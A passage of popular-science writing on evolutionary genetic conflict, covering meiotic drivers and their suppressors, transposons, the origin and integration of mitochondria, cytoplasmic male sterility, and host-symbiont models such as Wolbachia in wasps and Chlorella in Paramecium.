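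In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Dox* sits on the X chromosome and disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80% of an affected male's offspring are daughters. This helps the X chromosome but harms genes elsewhere, because the male makes fewer working sperm and has too many offspring of the more common sex. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes the suppressor of *Dox*, a modified copy called *Nmy*, which produces small RNAs that silence the original gene.

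In the model, a suppressor spreads if suppression harms the organism less than the distortion does. The table uses one set of values from the paper.

| | Weak distorter | Strong distorter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offspring inheriting it from a parent with one copy | 55% | 80% |
| Loss of offspring from distortion | 5% | 30% |
| Loss of offspring from suppression | 10% | 10% |
| Result | Spreads without suppression | Spreads, then disappears after a suppressor evolves |

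So the distorters that escape suppression are the ones that do little harm. They may not stay that way, because selection among distorters often favours stronger versions that get into more offspring. In this example, a distorter becomes a target for suppression if it evolves to lower its carrier's fitness by more than 10%. In the model, stronger distorters also usually disappear faster.

Suppressors may take a long time to arise, however, and new distorters keep appearing. Scott and West therefore also calculated the average distortion over long periods. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, it is approximately

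average distortion = *k* × *θ*/(1 − *θ*)

where *k* is the strength of each distorter and *θ* is the fraction of the genome that would gain from the distortion (Leigh's "cabal"). For the strong distorter in the table, *k* is 0.6. If 4% of the genome would gain, the average distortion is only 0.025. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate makes no difference to this result, because it speeds up the arrival of distorters and suppressors equally.

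The 4% figure is realistic, since Scott and West estimate that about this share of the genes in a woman's cells would gain from a bias towards daughters. These are the genes on the X chromosomes and those outside the nucleus, such as mitochondrial genes. In *D. melanogaster*, about 0.1% of genes, those on the Y chromosome, would gain from a bias towards sons.

Experiments with flies support the model's main prediction. In two *Drosophila* species, suppression evolved in populations with an X-linked driver. Wild populations of *D. simulans* with stronger distortion also tend to have stronger suppression.

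### Where the parliament argument is weaker

Scott and West's model leaves out the selfish element SD, which gains by killing rival sperm and doesn't need to change a trait such as the sex ratio. The model also equates the organism's interest with that of the majority of its genes, so it can't represent a case in which most of the genome would gain from distorting a trait.

The *t* haplotype, a driver in house mice, is harder to reconcile with Leigh's broader argument. This block of linked genes impairs the swimming of sperm that lack it, and males with one copy pass it to 90–100% of their offspring. Presgraves and colleagues report no known suppressors, despite extensive searches and plenty of time for them to evolve. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* puts the haplotype's age at 1.5 to 2 million years.

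The *t* haplotype is limited largely by the damage it does, since most variants kill embryos that inherit two copies. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that when both parents were carriers, the average litter fell from seven pups to four. The *t* haplotype therefore can't take over a population completely, but in some populations about 30% of mice carry it. Thousands of other genes share an interest in suppressing it, but that doesn't guarantee that one of them will produce a working suppressor.

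Scott and West also leave out transposons, which spread by inserting extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome. Fair meiosis does little to stop them, because a transposon with copies on many chromosomes will get into most sperm and eggs anyway. Transposons make up about half of the human genome.

Cells limit the damage by silencing transposons, often with small RNAs that match the transposons' sequences. Biologists first detected the P element, a transposon, in *D. melanogaster* in the 1970s, and American populations evolved the ability to silence it in less than 40 years. The plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control of one group of transposons. According to Ågren and colleagues' 2019 review, the plant now has more transposon-derived DNA than a related species has in its whole genome.

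In their 2024 overview of conflict resolution, Ågren and colleagues describe simulations by Huang and Lee in which the silencing of transposons could spread to neighbouring genes and disrupt them. They add that silencing one transposon leaves many others, and that it is practically impossible to make meiosis completely fair.

### Hidden drivers and changing majorities

Some suppressed drivers remain in the genome, where their suppressors hide the conflict without removing it. When biologists cross different species of *Drosophila*, some hybrids inherit a driver without its suppressor, and distorted sex ratios reappear.

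A silenced driver either evolves a way around the suppression or decays as mutations accumulate. *Dox* belongs to a family of similar genes that has expanded within about 250,000 years. Three closely related fly species each have 5 to 12 of these genes, and suppressors that probably target different members of the family. But Presgraves and colleagues stress that such arms races need not continue forever, and the remains of old drivers may be scattered through many genomes.

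Suppressing a selfish gene does not put any one gene in control of the genome. *Nmy* stops *Dox* from biasing the sex ratio, but it does not control the fly's other genes and still has only an even chance of entering each sperm. Which genes form the majority also depends on the trait. Genes on the X chromosome are in the minority when a bias towards daughters would help them, but for most other traits a selfish element harms them as it does the rest of the genome, so selection can favour suppressors there too.

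## Mitochondria and the cell that took them in

Fair meiosis applies only to the genes in the cell nucleus. Mitochondria still have a little DNA from their bacterial ancestor, and most animals inherit it only from their mother. That ancestor merged with an archaeon, a microbe that looks much like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life.

### How the partnership began

The biologist Lynn Margulis argued in 1967 that mitochondria were once free-living bacteria, and gene comparisons confirmed this by the early 1980s. *The Origin and Diversification of Mitochondria* (Roger, Muñoz-Gómez and Kamikawa, 2017) sets out what biologists now agree on. The host was related to the Asgard archaea, and the bacterium to the alphaproteobacteria. All known eukaryotes descend from a cell that already had mitochondria, although one lineage has since lost them completely.

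Nobody has found a living descendant of any earlier stage, so biologists still dispute how the partners first met. Many theories begin with cooperation, usually syntrophy, in which two microbes break down a food that neither could alone. In the hydrogen hypothesis, for example, the bacterium gave off hydrogen and the archaeon lived on it. Other theories begin with a predator that swallowed bacteria and failed to digest some of them, or with a parasite that invaded its host.

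*Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* (Zachar and Boza, 2020) suggests that one partner probably exploited the other at first. It notes that there is no evidence that syntrophy has led one microbe to live inside another, whereas parasites inside cells have often evolved into useful partners. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) describes exploitation as the simpler route, because a partnership that relies on mutual benefit from the start often needs complex safeguards.

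A cooperative start remains possible, though. *Eco-evolutionary modelling of microbial syntrophy indicates the robustness of cross-feeding over cross-facilitation* compares two kinds of partnership. Selfish mutants can undermine one in which each microbe secretes enzymes that help the other feed. But if each microbe eats waste that would otherwise slow its partner's growth, cooperators eventually win, which makes sense because the waste is also food for the microbe that eats it.

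The bacterium's family tree might settle the matter. Many analyses place mitochondria within or beside the Rickettsiales, a group of bacteria that live only inside other cells, which would fit a parasitic start. But Roger and colleagues warn that tree-building methods can wrongly group mitochondria with Rickettsiales because both have fast-evolving genomes with a similar chemical bias. If mitochondria branched off earlier, their ancestor was more likely free-living.

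*Obligate intracellular bacterial pathogens as major players in the metabolic integration* (Ball, Baurain and colleagues, 2025) argues against the hydrogen hypothesis on different grounds. Bacteria confined to a host quickly lose genes they don't use. A bacterium that supplied hydrogen inside an oxygen-free cell would have had no use for its respiration genes, and without them it could never have become a mitochondrion. Respiration must therefore have been useful from the beginning. Ball and colleagues suggest that the bacterium may have protected its host by consuming oxygen, which could also have been a cooperative arrangement.

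### Living and reproducing together

Moving into another cell doesn't in itself align a bacterium's interests with its host's. In *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) modelled hosts and symbionts that can't survive apart. Anything the host provides goes to all the symbionts inside it, so it doesn't affect competition among them. Within one host, the symbiont that diverts the most resources to its own reproduction has the advantage. Only competition between hosts can favour symbionts that help their host.

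Selfish symbionts do especially well if they can move between hosts. Suppose each host contains 1,000 symbionts and a selfish mutation gives a 0.01% advantage within the host. In the simplest version of the model, which ignores effects on the host, chance largely decides which variants survive if symbionts never move. Under Lynch and colleagues' formula, the less selfish variant is then present at about 45% of the relevant positions in the symbiont's genome. If there are a million hosts and one in a hundred receives a symbiont from elsewhere each generation, that share falls to 1.5%.

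When a symbiont passes only from host parent to offspring, its interests can align with the host's. But if the host population is too small, chance outweighs selection between hosts, and the symbiont still evolves to exploit its host.

Joint reproduction may also be slow to evolve. In *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025) modelled how well partners can live apart and how often they reproduce together as two separate traits. Early on, mutual dependence evolves faster than joint reproduction, so there can be a period when neither partner can easily leave but each can still reproduce separately. The merger may never be completed, particularly if the environment can support only a limited number of merged pairs.

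### Where the bacterium's genes went

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion had more than 1,000 genes, according to *Cytonuclear integration and coevolution* (Sloan, Warren and colleagues, 2018). The mitochondria of the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes kept only 69 of the bacterium's protein-coding genes. Most lineages have since lost more, leaving 66 in one single-celled organism and two in another.

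Human mitochondrial DNA has 37 genes. Thirteen code for proteins, and the other 24 produce RNA that helps build those proteins. But Roger and colleagues report that mitochondria typically contain more than 1,000 different proteins, so genes in the nucleus code for about 99% of them.

Many of the missing genes simply disappeared because the host already had an equivalent or because life inside a cell made them unnecessary. Others moved to the nucleus in several steps:

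1. A mitochondrion breaks down and releases DNA, and a piece of it ends up in a chromosome. Most such insertions do nothing and eventually disappear.
2. Occasionally, an inserted gene acquires the control sequences it needs to work in the nucleus. If the mitochondrion still needs the protein, the gene must also acquire a sequence that directs the protein there.
3. The cell now has two working copies, sometimes for tens of millions of years. If the mitochondrion loses its copy, the transfer is complete.

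DNA moves almost entirely from the mitochondria to the nucleus. A cell has many mitochondria and can survive when one breaks open and releases its DNA, but it rarely releases DNA from its nucleus. Sloan and colleagues describe the biologist Ford Doolittle's argument that this difference alone could act as a ratchet, moving control to the nucleus even if the host gained nothing from each transfer. They doubt that ratchets explain everything, but the argument is a good reason not to treat every loss of one partner's independence as a victory for the other.

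Not all the nuclear genes for mitochondrial proteins came from the bacterium. Only 10–20% of mitochondrial proteins clearly trace back to alphaproteobacteria, and another 20–30% have relatives in a broader group of bacteria. About 40% have no known bacterial or archaeal relatives, and many of those evolved after the merger.

It is less clear why mitochondria still have any genes. One theory is that each mitochondrion needs to adjust its own energy-producing machinery quickly, which is easier with the genes on site. Another is that some proteins can't get into the mitochondria if they are made outside them. When researchers made human cells produce 12 of these proteins outside the mitochondria, the proteins went to the wrong part of the cell, even with the correct targeting sequence attached. On either theory, the remaining genes stayed because moving them would have damaged the cell, so keeping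 them there benefits both partners.

### Which partner drove the integration?

Once the nucleus held most of the genes, their proteins had to get back into the mitochondria. Many of these proteins have a short targeting sequence at one end. Channels in the mitochondrion's two membranes let the protein through, and an enzyme inside usually cuts the sequence off.

On the "insiders" view, the bacterium adapted its own membrane proteins to import the host's proteins. Gross and Bhattacharya (2011), in *Endosymbiont or host*, defend an "outsiders" view, in which the host first controlled the bacterium's outer membrane and then worked inwards. Several parts of the import machinery descend from bacterial proteins, which seems to favour the "insiders" view. Gross and Bhattacharya reply that the genes for all of the machinery are now in the nucleus, where evolution could have modified them.

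They also note that captive bacteria tend to lose functions and rarely evolve new ones. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium about 60 million years ago. The bacterium's genome has since shrunk to about a third of its original size and shows almost no sign of new functions.

I find this argument persuasive about where most of the later changes happened, but it can't show where the first ones did, because nearly all the genes eventually moved. Gross and Bhattacharya acknowledge that one of the channels may have begun in the bacterium. They also suggest that the bacterium's genome was decaying and that the host took over failing functions that both partners relied on, so their account doesn't imply that the host gained at the bacterium's expense.

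Ball and colleagues describe a less peaceful possibility, that the mitochondrial import system may have started as a bacterium's defence against its host. Mitochondrial targeting sequences resemble small proteins that cells use to kill bacteria. The bacterium might have defended itself by drawing in these proteins and destroying them. If another gene then happened to land beside the gene for one of these toxins, the cell would have made a combined protein, and the bacterium would have drawn that in too.

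The nucleus also came to control mitochondrial division. Free-living bacteria divide by tightening a ring of protein inside the cell. Early eukaryotes kept parts of this system and added a second ring around the outside of the mitochondrion. According to Roger and colleagues, animals, fungi and plants have since lost the inner system. Their mitochondria can't divide without proteins that the nucleus encodes.

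### Why mitochondria usually come from one parent

The cell's control over mitochondrial division doesn't stop one type of mitochondrial DNA from copying itself faster than another in the same cell. A human cell contains hundreds or thousands of copies of this DNA, so different types have many opportunities to compete. This competition matters most if unrelated mitochondria can end up in the same cell.

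Suppose mitochondria came from both parents, and a mutant type copied itself so fast that it replaced every other type in the cell. Suppose it also produced energy so badly that three in ten of the offspring that inherited it died. If a mutant carrier and a normal partner had ten offspring, all ten would inherit the mutant and seven would survive. A normal couple would have ten surviving offspring, or five for each parent. The mutant would therefore increase by a factor of 7/5 each generation while it was rare, despite the deaths it caused.

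If offspring inherit mitochondria only from their mother, the same mutant has no paternal mitochondria to displace. A mother who carries it has seven surviving offspring and a normal mother has ten, so the mutant declines. One-parent inheritance thus removes the advantage of outcompeting a partner's mitochondria, and a mitochondrial lineage does best when the females carrying it reproduce well.

In baker's yeast, which inherits mitochondria from both parents, mitochondrial DNA can spread even when it harms the cell. Some yeast mutants have lost most of their mitochondrial DNA and can't respire. When certain of these mutants mate with normal yeast, nearly all the offspring inherit the defective DNA.

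An experiment on mice suggests that mixing can cause harm even when both types of mitochondria are healthy. In *Heteroplasmy of mouse mtDNA is genetically unstable and results in altered behavior* (2012), Sharpley and colleagues bred mice with a mixture of mitochondrial DNA from two strains, NZB and 129, and kept the nuclear genes the same. The NZB type tended to disappear over generations of inheritance through females, and some descendants had only one type. Mice that still had both were less active, ate less, reacted more strongly to stress and did worse on tests of learning and memory than mice with either type alone.

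This supports one-parent inheritance, but for a slightly different reason than in the example. The harm came from combining the two strains' DNA. Neither strain's DNA was defective, so the experiment didn't test whether harmful, fast-copying mitochondria take over. *Low-level mitochondrial heteroplasmy modulates DNA replication, glucose metabolism and lifespan in mice* also found shorter lives and poorer glucose metabolism in mice with more mixing at one site in their mitochondrial DNA. One-parent inheritance may have evolved partly because it avoids such mismatches.

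New mutants can still arise within a mother's own cells. Mammals reduce this problem by building each egg's mitochondrial population from a small sample of the mother's copies of mitochondrial DNA. Some eggs therefore get many defective copies and others few, which makes it easier for selection to remove the worst.

### The conflict over males

Inheriting mitochondria only from the mother reduces competition between them but creates a different conflict. A male can pass on his nuclear genes but not his mitochondrial genes.

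The effects are easiest to see in plants whose flowers produce both pollen and seeds. In well over a hundred species, botanists have found plants that make no working pollen because of a mitochondrial gene. They call this cytoplasmic male sterility. A plant that saves resources on pollen may produce a few more seeds, as in this invented example:

| | Normal plant | Male-sterile plant |
|---|---|---|
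| Seeds produced | 100 | 110 |
| Seeds fathered through pollen | 100 | 0 |
| Seeds that inherit its mitochondrial genes | 100 | 110 |
| Seeds that inherit a given nuclear gene copy | 100 | 55 |

The mitochondrial gene spreads even though it nearly halves the transmission of every nuclear gene. Selection therefore favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production. Their advantage grows as male-sterile plants become common, because each remaining pollen producer fathers more seeds.

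In one variety of maize, the sterility gene is made up of pieces from other mitochondrial genes. Its protein damages the tissue that feeds developing pollen. The nuclear gene *Rf1* restores fertility partly by reducing the amount of this protein. Many restorer genes in other plants similarly interfere with the RNA copied from the sterility gene.

Sometimes restorer genes are so common that every plant looks normal. When researchers crossed two species of monkeyflower, some hybrids inherited mitochondria from one species without the matching restorer and produced no working pollen. The conflict already existed in that species, but the restorer had masked it, as with the suppressed drivers that reappear in hybrid flies.

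Animals have a related problem, which biologists call the mother's curse. A mitochondrial mutation that harms only males can persist because selection on mitochondria acts through females. Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, a mitochondrial disease that causes blindness, affects men much more often than women. Milot, Moreau and colleagues traced one of the mutations behind it through French-Canadian family records in *Mother's curse neutralizes natural selection against a human genetic disease over three centuries* (2017). Male carriers had lower reproductive success but female carriers did not, and selection did not remove the mutation.

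A mitochondrial mutation that sterilises a plant's pollen can spread because it leads to more seeds. But mitochondrial genes need not gain from the harm they cause. A mutation that blinds men may persist because their losses don't affect its transmission. Nuclear genes would benefit from correcting the harm in both cases.

### Mutual benefit or exploitation?

Many biologists describe the merger as good for both sides. *Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level* gives the usual account, in which the early mitochondrion supplied energy and nutrients and received protection, transport and food in return. Descendants of its DNA are now in nearly every animal, plant and fungus, which looks like a great evolutionary success.

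Keeling and McCutcheon (2017), in *Endosymbiosis: The feeling is not mutual*, argue that the relationship looks more like exploitation by the host. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) cites them for the point that the costs and benefits depend on the point of reference. A mitochondrion today benefits enormously from its host compared with trying to live alone, but only because its lineage has lost the genes it would need to survive outside it.

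A fairer comparison would be with how the bacterium's descendants would have done if it had stayed free. Nobody can know that, but staying free was evidently not hopeless, since some alphaproteobacteria that never became organelles are among the most abundant bacteria in the ocean.

The host can't easily leave either. Mitochondria make iron–sulphur clusters, which the cell needs to copy and repair its nuclear DNA, and even yeast cells that can live without respiration die if their mitochondria stop making them. Oborník (2022), in *Organellar Evolution*, explains how such dependence can arise without any new benefit. If both partners can do a job, one can lose the ability without immediate harm and then depends on the other. Lynch and colleagues likewise find that hosts and symbionts often end up in a stalemate in which the host is no better off than before they coevolved.

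Mutual dependence therefore can't decide between the two views. The nucleus's control over mitochondria is stronger evidence for exploitation, since it supplies nearly all their proteins and they can't divide without it. But the nucleus has not completely silenced the mitochondrial genes, or male-sterile plants would not exist. This matters for Rainey's warning that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, because a partner that has lost most of its independence can still do considerable damage.

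### What is left of the mitochondrion's interest

The bacterium's genes no longer share a single interest, so we can't say whether the bacterium as a whole won or lost. A bacterial gene that moved to the nucleus now passes through both sperm and eggs. If a mitochondrial gene makes a plant male-sterile, the transferred gene loses out like every other nuclear gene, whatever its ancestry, and selection would favour it if it restored the pollen. Roger and colleagues report that 30–40% of the nuclear genes that clearly came from alphaproteobacteria no longer work in the mitochondria.

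"The mitochondrion's interest" can only mean the interest of the genes still inside it, of which there are 37 in humans. *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei* treats the former host and bacterium as parts of one new entity, and for most purposes this seems right. For example, a mutation that gives a woman's cells more energy and helps her have more children benefits both her nuclear and mitochondrial genes.

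The exceptions concern males and competition between mitochondrial lineages. If fathers began to pass on their mitochondria, fast-copying mutants would again have rivals to replace. Hidden sterility genes would again stop pollen production in a plant population that lost its restorer genes. In both cases the merger has suppressed the conflict without removing it, and the transferred bacterial genes now share the nucleus's interest in keeping it suppressed.

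## Living symbioses: dependence without agreement

Biologists can separate the partners in some living symbioses to see how well each does alone, and a few symbioses began recently enough for biologists to observe. These symbioses offer a good test of the common assumption that partners that can't live apart must share the same interests. Biologists can't run the same test on a mitochondrion and a human cell, because both lineages lost the ability to live alone long ago.

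### Amoebas that came to need an infection

In the 1960s, bacteria infected a laboratory strain of amoebas that the biologist Kwang Jeon was studying. As Sullivan (2017) recounts in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, the infection devastated the population, but a few amoebas survived with the bacteria living inside them. Their descendants each carried about 42,000 bacteria and could no longer live without them. When Jeon's group infected healthy amoebas with the same bacteria, those amoebas also became dependent on the bacteria within 18 months, or about 200 cell generations.

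Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, removed the bacteria by keeping the amoebas at 26.5°C, and the amoebas lost viability. Injecting fresh bacteria could rescue them at first, but after a longer time without bacteria the damage was irreversible.

The amoebas don't seem to have gained anything by losing their independence. The infected strain copes worse with starvation, overfeeding and heat than its uninfected relatives. The amoebas' need for the bacteria must have some cause other than the one Sullivan suggests, which is that the bacteria shut down the amoeba's gene for an essential enzyme and then supplied the enzyme themselves. That gene does shut down, but the amoeba has a second gene for the same enzyme, which keeps working even after the bacteria are gone.

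Sullivan calls such cases "addictive symbiosis" and compares them to bottled water. As more people buy it, builders install fewer drinking fountains, and then people need the bottles. As with mitochondria, it is fairer to compare the amoebas that now need the bacteria with amoebas that never had them, to estimate how the lineage would have done without the merger.

Beneficial symbioses may quite often begin as parasitism. In an analysis of family trees cited by Sørensen and colleagues, 32 of 42 beneficial bacterial symbionts appeared to have begun as parasites and nine as mutually beneficial partners. The origin of the remaining one was unclear.

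### A wasp that can't make eggs alone

The wasp *Asobara tabida* lays its eggs in fruit fly larvae. Its cells contain *Wolbachia*, bacteria that pass from a mother to her offspring through the egg. *Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp* reports that females cured of the infection with antibiotics produced no mature eggs. The same treatment did not affect egg production in a closely related wasp that doesn't carry *Wolbachia*, so the drug itself was probably not the cause.

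Each wasp carries three strains of *Wolbachia*. In *Intra-individual coexistence of a Wolbachia strain required for host oogenesis* (2004), Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues used low doses of antibiotic to breed wasps with different combinations of the strains. Only one strain was needed to produce eggs. Females with that strain alone made about 255 egg cells each, as many as females with all three. None of the 78 females cured of all three made any.

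The other two strains manipulate the wasp's reproduction. If a male carries one of them and his mate does not, about 78% of their daughters die. Females that carry the strain keep their daughters whichever male they mate with, so they gradually replace females without it. A single wasp therefore contains one strain it needs to reproduce and two that spread by killing the daughters of uninfected females.

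The wasp's ancestors must have made eggs without help. Kremer, Charif and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Wolbachia on host gene expression in an obligatory symbiosis*, point out that no other species in the genus needs *Wolbachia* for this, which suggests that the dependence evolved recently. They also note that removing the bacteria causes cells in the wasp's egg chambers to self-destruct. The review *Wolbachia and the insect immune system* describes a possible explanation:

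1. The wasp's cells responded to infection by self-destructing.
2. *Wolbachia* evolved to suppress this response.
3. Normal egg development requires some cell death, so selection favoured wasps with a stronger self-destruct signal.
4. Without *Wolbachia* to suppress it, the stronger signal now destroys the eggs.

A driver who steers against a steady crosswind will swerve when the wind drops, but that doesn't mean the wind was helping.

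Dedeine and colleagues also consider that the wasp's own genes for making eggs may have decayed because the bacteria could do the same job. Or the bacteria may leave a toxin in every egg and supply the antidote only to daughters that inherit them. The toxin would be outright coercion, but it could not by itself have made the strain spread, because infected mothers would sometimes have sterile daughters. The strain may have spread alongside the other two strains.

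### Who benefits inside *Paramecium*?

In the amoeba and the wasp, the host became dependent on bacteria that may never have helped it. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled freshwater organism, instead exchanges nutrients with the 300 to 500 green algae of the genus *Chlorella* that live inside it. The algae photosynthesise and pass an estimated 57% of the carbon they capture to the host, mostly as the sugar maltose. The host supplies them with carbon dioxide and with nitrogen, probably in amino acids. When the host divides, both daughter cells inherit algae.

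Biologists can measure what each partner gains from a symbiosis by separating the partners and growing each alone. Sørensen and colleagues review experiments by Lowe and colleagues that did this with hosts and their algae at different light levels. In the dark, hosts with algae grew more slowly than hosts without them. The benefit to the host increased with the light, and in bright light hosts with algae did much better. The algae never benefited, since they grew faster outside the host than inside it at every light level.

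The host also controls how many algae it contains. The number is highest in dim light and lower both in the dark and in bright light. In a mathematical model by Dean and colleagues, this pattern gives the host the most carbon for the nitrogen it gives up. The algae inside the host seem to be more deprived of nitrogen than free-living ones. If darkness or a chemical stops them from photosynthesising, the host eventually digests or expels them.

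Corals have a similar arrangement with their algae. The algae give the coral about 95% of what they produce by photosynthesis, and their numbers double only every 70 to 100 days, compared with every three days when they live freely.

However, growth in a well-supplied laboratory culture may underestimate what the algae gain. In *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival*, Okada, Fujiwara and colleagues (2025) kept both partners in the light in nitrogen-free water and gave the hosts no prey. *Chlorella* alone roughly doubled in the first week and then almost stopped dividing. By day 14, the cells had nearly lost their colour and some had broken apart. *Paramecium* without algae had all died by day 17. Together, both partners survived for at least three weeks, and the algae stayed green.

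They survived because the host was eating some of its algae. At any time it was digesting up to about 2% of them, and the nitrogen this released apparently let the others keep dividing. The number of algae per host stayed roughly constant. Okada and colleagues describe this as farming. The host digested some algae even when it had bacteria to eat.

So the partnership can benefit the algae, at least as a population, when nutrients are very scarce. But the partners may still disagree on how many algae the host should digest. If the host could survive on slightly fewer, eating fewer would let the algae leave more descendants, but the host might do better with the extra food.

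An alga that does better inside its host than outside may still be worse off than if the host did not exist. Sørensen and colleagues describe a model by Law and Dieckmann in which a free-living organism has to spend resources on avoiding capture. Suppose it would have ten offspring if there were no host, five if it lived freely but had to defend itself, and seven if it lived inside the host. Selection could then favour staying inside, and biologists would call the relationship mutually beneficial because seven is more than five, even though the organism would do best with no host.

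### How transmission affects a symbiont's interests

Whether a symbiont gains by harming its host depends largely on how it reaches new hosts. It can pass vertically, from a host to its offspring, or horizontally, between unrelated hosts.

Suppose a host with a mild strain of symbiont has ten offspring and a host with a harmful strain has six. If the symbionts pass only from parent to offspring (vertical transmission), the mild strain reaches ten new hosts and the harmful one reaches six, so the mild strain spreads faster. But suppose the symbionts can also infect unrelated hosts, and the harmful strain uses what it takes from its host to produce more infectious cells. If it infects eight unrelated hosts and the mild strain infects two, the harmful strain reaches 14 new hosts in total and the mild one reaches 12, so the harmful strain spreads faster.

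In 2006, the biologists Joel Sachs and Thomas Wilcox tested this idea with a jellyfish and the algae that live in it. They passed some lines of algae only from parent jellyfish to offspring and others only between unrelated jellyfish. The lines that moved between unrelated jellyfish evolved to multiply faster inside their hosts and harmed them more.

*Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis* (Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers grew nine strains of *Bradyrhizobium*, bacteria that normally live in partnership with plants, for 30 growth cycles without plants. Four strains adapted to the laboratory conditions, and two of those four then performed worse as partners. Life outside the host can therefore reduce cooperation, although it often did not do so in this small experiment.

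Partnerships can also be stable under horizontal transmission. Bobtail squid take up their light-producing bacteria from the surrounding water, and legumes take up nitrogen-fixing bacteria from the soil. Both hosts can screen or punish poor partners.

Vertical transmission also has limits, because it aligns a symbiont's interests only with those of hosts that can pass it on. *Wolbachia*, like mitochondria, passes through females, so a strain loses nothing by killing the daughters of uninfected females.

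Fisher and colleagues' 2017 comparison of many symbioses, which Sørensen and colleagues cite, suggests that mutual dependence is more likely to evolve when transmission is vertical. Dependence and shared interests therefore often occur together, which may be why people confuse them. But the partners' interests align mainly because they share a route into the next generation.

### When inseparable partners still exploit each other

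Brockhurst and colleagues write that vertical transmission combined with dependence "necessarily creates strong alignment" between the partners' interests. The model by Lynch and colleagues gives a more qualified answer, because even strictly vertical transmission isn't enough when the host population is too small. The threshold above which selection favours helpful symbionts is:

*N* = *β*(2*Nm* + *K*)/*α*

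Here *N* is the number of hosts and *K* is the number of symbionts in each. A small genetic change that makes a symbiont more helpful raises the host's fitness by a fraction *α* and lowers the symbiont's fitness by a fraction *β* relative to other symbionts in the same host. In each generation, a host receives a symbiont from elsewhere with probability *m*.

With strictly vertical transmission, *m* is zero and the threshold is *βK*/*α*. The table shows the model's predictions when *α* and *β* are both 0.01%. Each figure is the expected share of the relevant positions in the symbiont's genome that have the helpful variant. At 50%, selection favours neither helping nor exploiting the host.

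| Number of hosts | 100 symbionts per host, vertical only | 10,000 symbionts per host, vertical only | 10,000 symbionts per host, one newcomer per host each generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 50% | 2% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

Selection is more effective in large populations because chance matters less. Having many symbionts per host makes within-host selection for exploitation more effective, while having many hosts does the same for between-host selection for helpfulness. But when symbionts move between hosts, they compete as one large population, so adding hosts makes exploitation worse. With one newcomer per host each generation, symbionts can evolve to be helpful only if *α* is more than twice *β*.

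The disagreement with Brockhurst and colleagues is about mutation. If all the symbionts in a host were identical and stayed that way, none could gain at another's expense. But new mutants keep appearing, and one that takes more from the host can replace the other symbionts in that host before competition between hosts has any effect.

Fast turnover makes this more likely, because more mutants and newcomers get a chance to take over within one host generation. High mutation rates can also weaken selection between hosts. When helpful mutations arise in separate lineages that can't exchange genes, they compete with each other, and some disappear. A symbiont that makes its host cell larger can add to the problem if the cell then holds more symbionts.

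Meanwhile, the host evolves to take more from its symbionts. Suppose exploitation by the symbionts cuts a host's output from 100 offspring to 80, and the host's own adaptations then raise it by a quarter, back to 100. Both partners have changed a great deal, but neither has gained an advantage.

The model can't show how common such stalemates are, because it assumes that every genetic change that helps one partner harms the other. The hosts also can't evolve to keep newcomers out or to control which symbionts they pass on, as they do in Frank's model of domestication. Lynch and colleagues accept that some partnerships opened up new ways of life, as when bacteria supplied sap-feeding insects with nutrients missing from their diet.

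### Mergers made on purpose

Some biologists now create symbioses deliberately. In one experiment that Brockhurst and colleagues describe, researchers took symbiosis genes from a bacterium that fixes nitrogen for plants and put them into *Ralstonia solanacearum*, a bacterium that causes disease in plants. As *Ralstonia* evolved in the laboratory, it became able to live in nodules on the roots of *Mimosa pudica* and lost some of the genetic machinery it had used to cause disease.

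In 2024, a team led by Julia Vorholt at ETH Zurich injected bacteria into the cells of a fungus, *Rhizopus microsporus*, through a microscopic hollow needle. When the team injected *E. coli*, the fungus formed internal walls that stopped the partnership from developing. The team also injected *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, which lives naturally inside other strains of the same fungus. A small proportion of the fungus's spores inherited this bacterium, so the new symbiosis had vertical transmission from the beginning.

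At first, carrying the bacteria greatly reduced the fungus's success. Over successive generations, the researchers selected only spores that contained bacteria. The fungus accumulated mutations, and the partnership became far more successful. In their new host, the bacteria also made a toxin that they make in their natural one. But because of the selection, a fungus that got rid of the bacteria would have left no descendants in the experiment, even if it grew better without them.

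## Cells in a body and bodies that fuse

The cells of a large animal mostly aren't in constant conflict, because they all descend from one fertilised egg. We might expect such conflict from their number alone, since in Lynch and colleagues' model of symbiosis, exploitation became more likely as the number of symbionts per host rose. A human body contains trillions of cells, while a *Paramecium* carries only a few hundred algae.

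### Starting from one cell

In a life cycle with a single-cell bottleneck, each new body grows from one cell, so its cells are nearly identical genetically. The first multicellular organisms were probably small clumps of cells that stayed together after dividing. Bourke argues that the cells in these clumps had no potential conflict, because so few cell divisions gave mutations hardly any opportunity to arise. He adds that this was possible only because cells had already evolved ways to control transposons, meiotic drivers and competition between mitochondria.

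As bodies grew larger, mutation brought back conflict between cells. In *Multicellularity in animals*, Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) point out that two cells can be almost identical genetically and still be in conflict, because conflict depends on their relatedness (*r*) at the gene that affects the behaviour. A new mutation is present in one cell but not its neighbours, so *r* at that gene is zero. If the mutation makes the cell divide faster, its descendants can spread through the body even if this harms the body.

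The bottleneck doesn't prevent this, but it separates the mutants from the normal cells in the next generation. An egg with the mutation grows into a body whose cells all carry it, and that body has to compete with normal ones. An animal that reproduces by splitting in two may pass a mixture of mutant and normal cells to both halves, so the competition continues inside each half.

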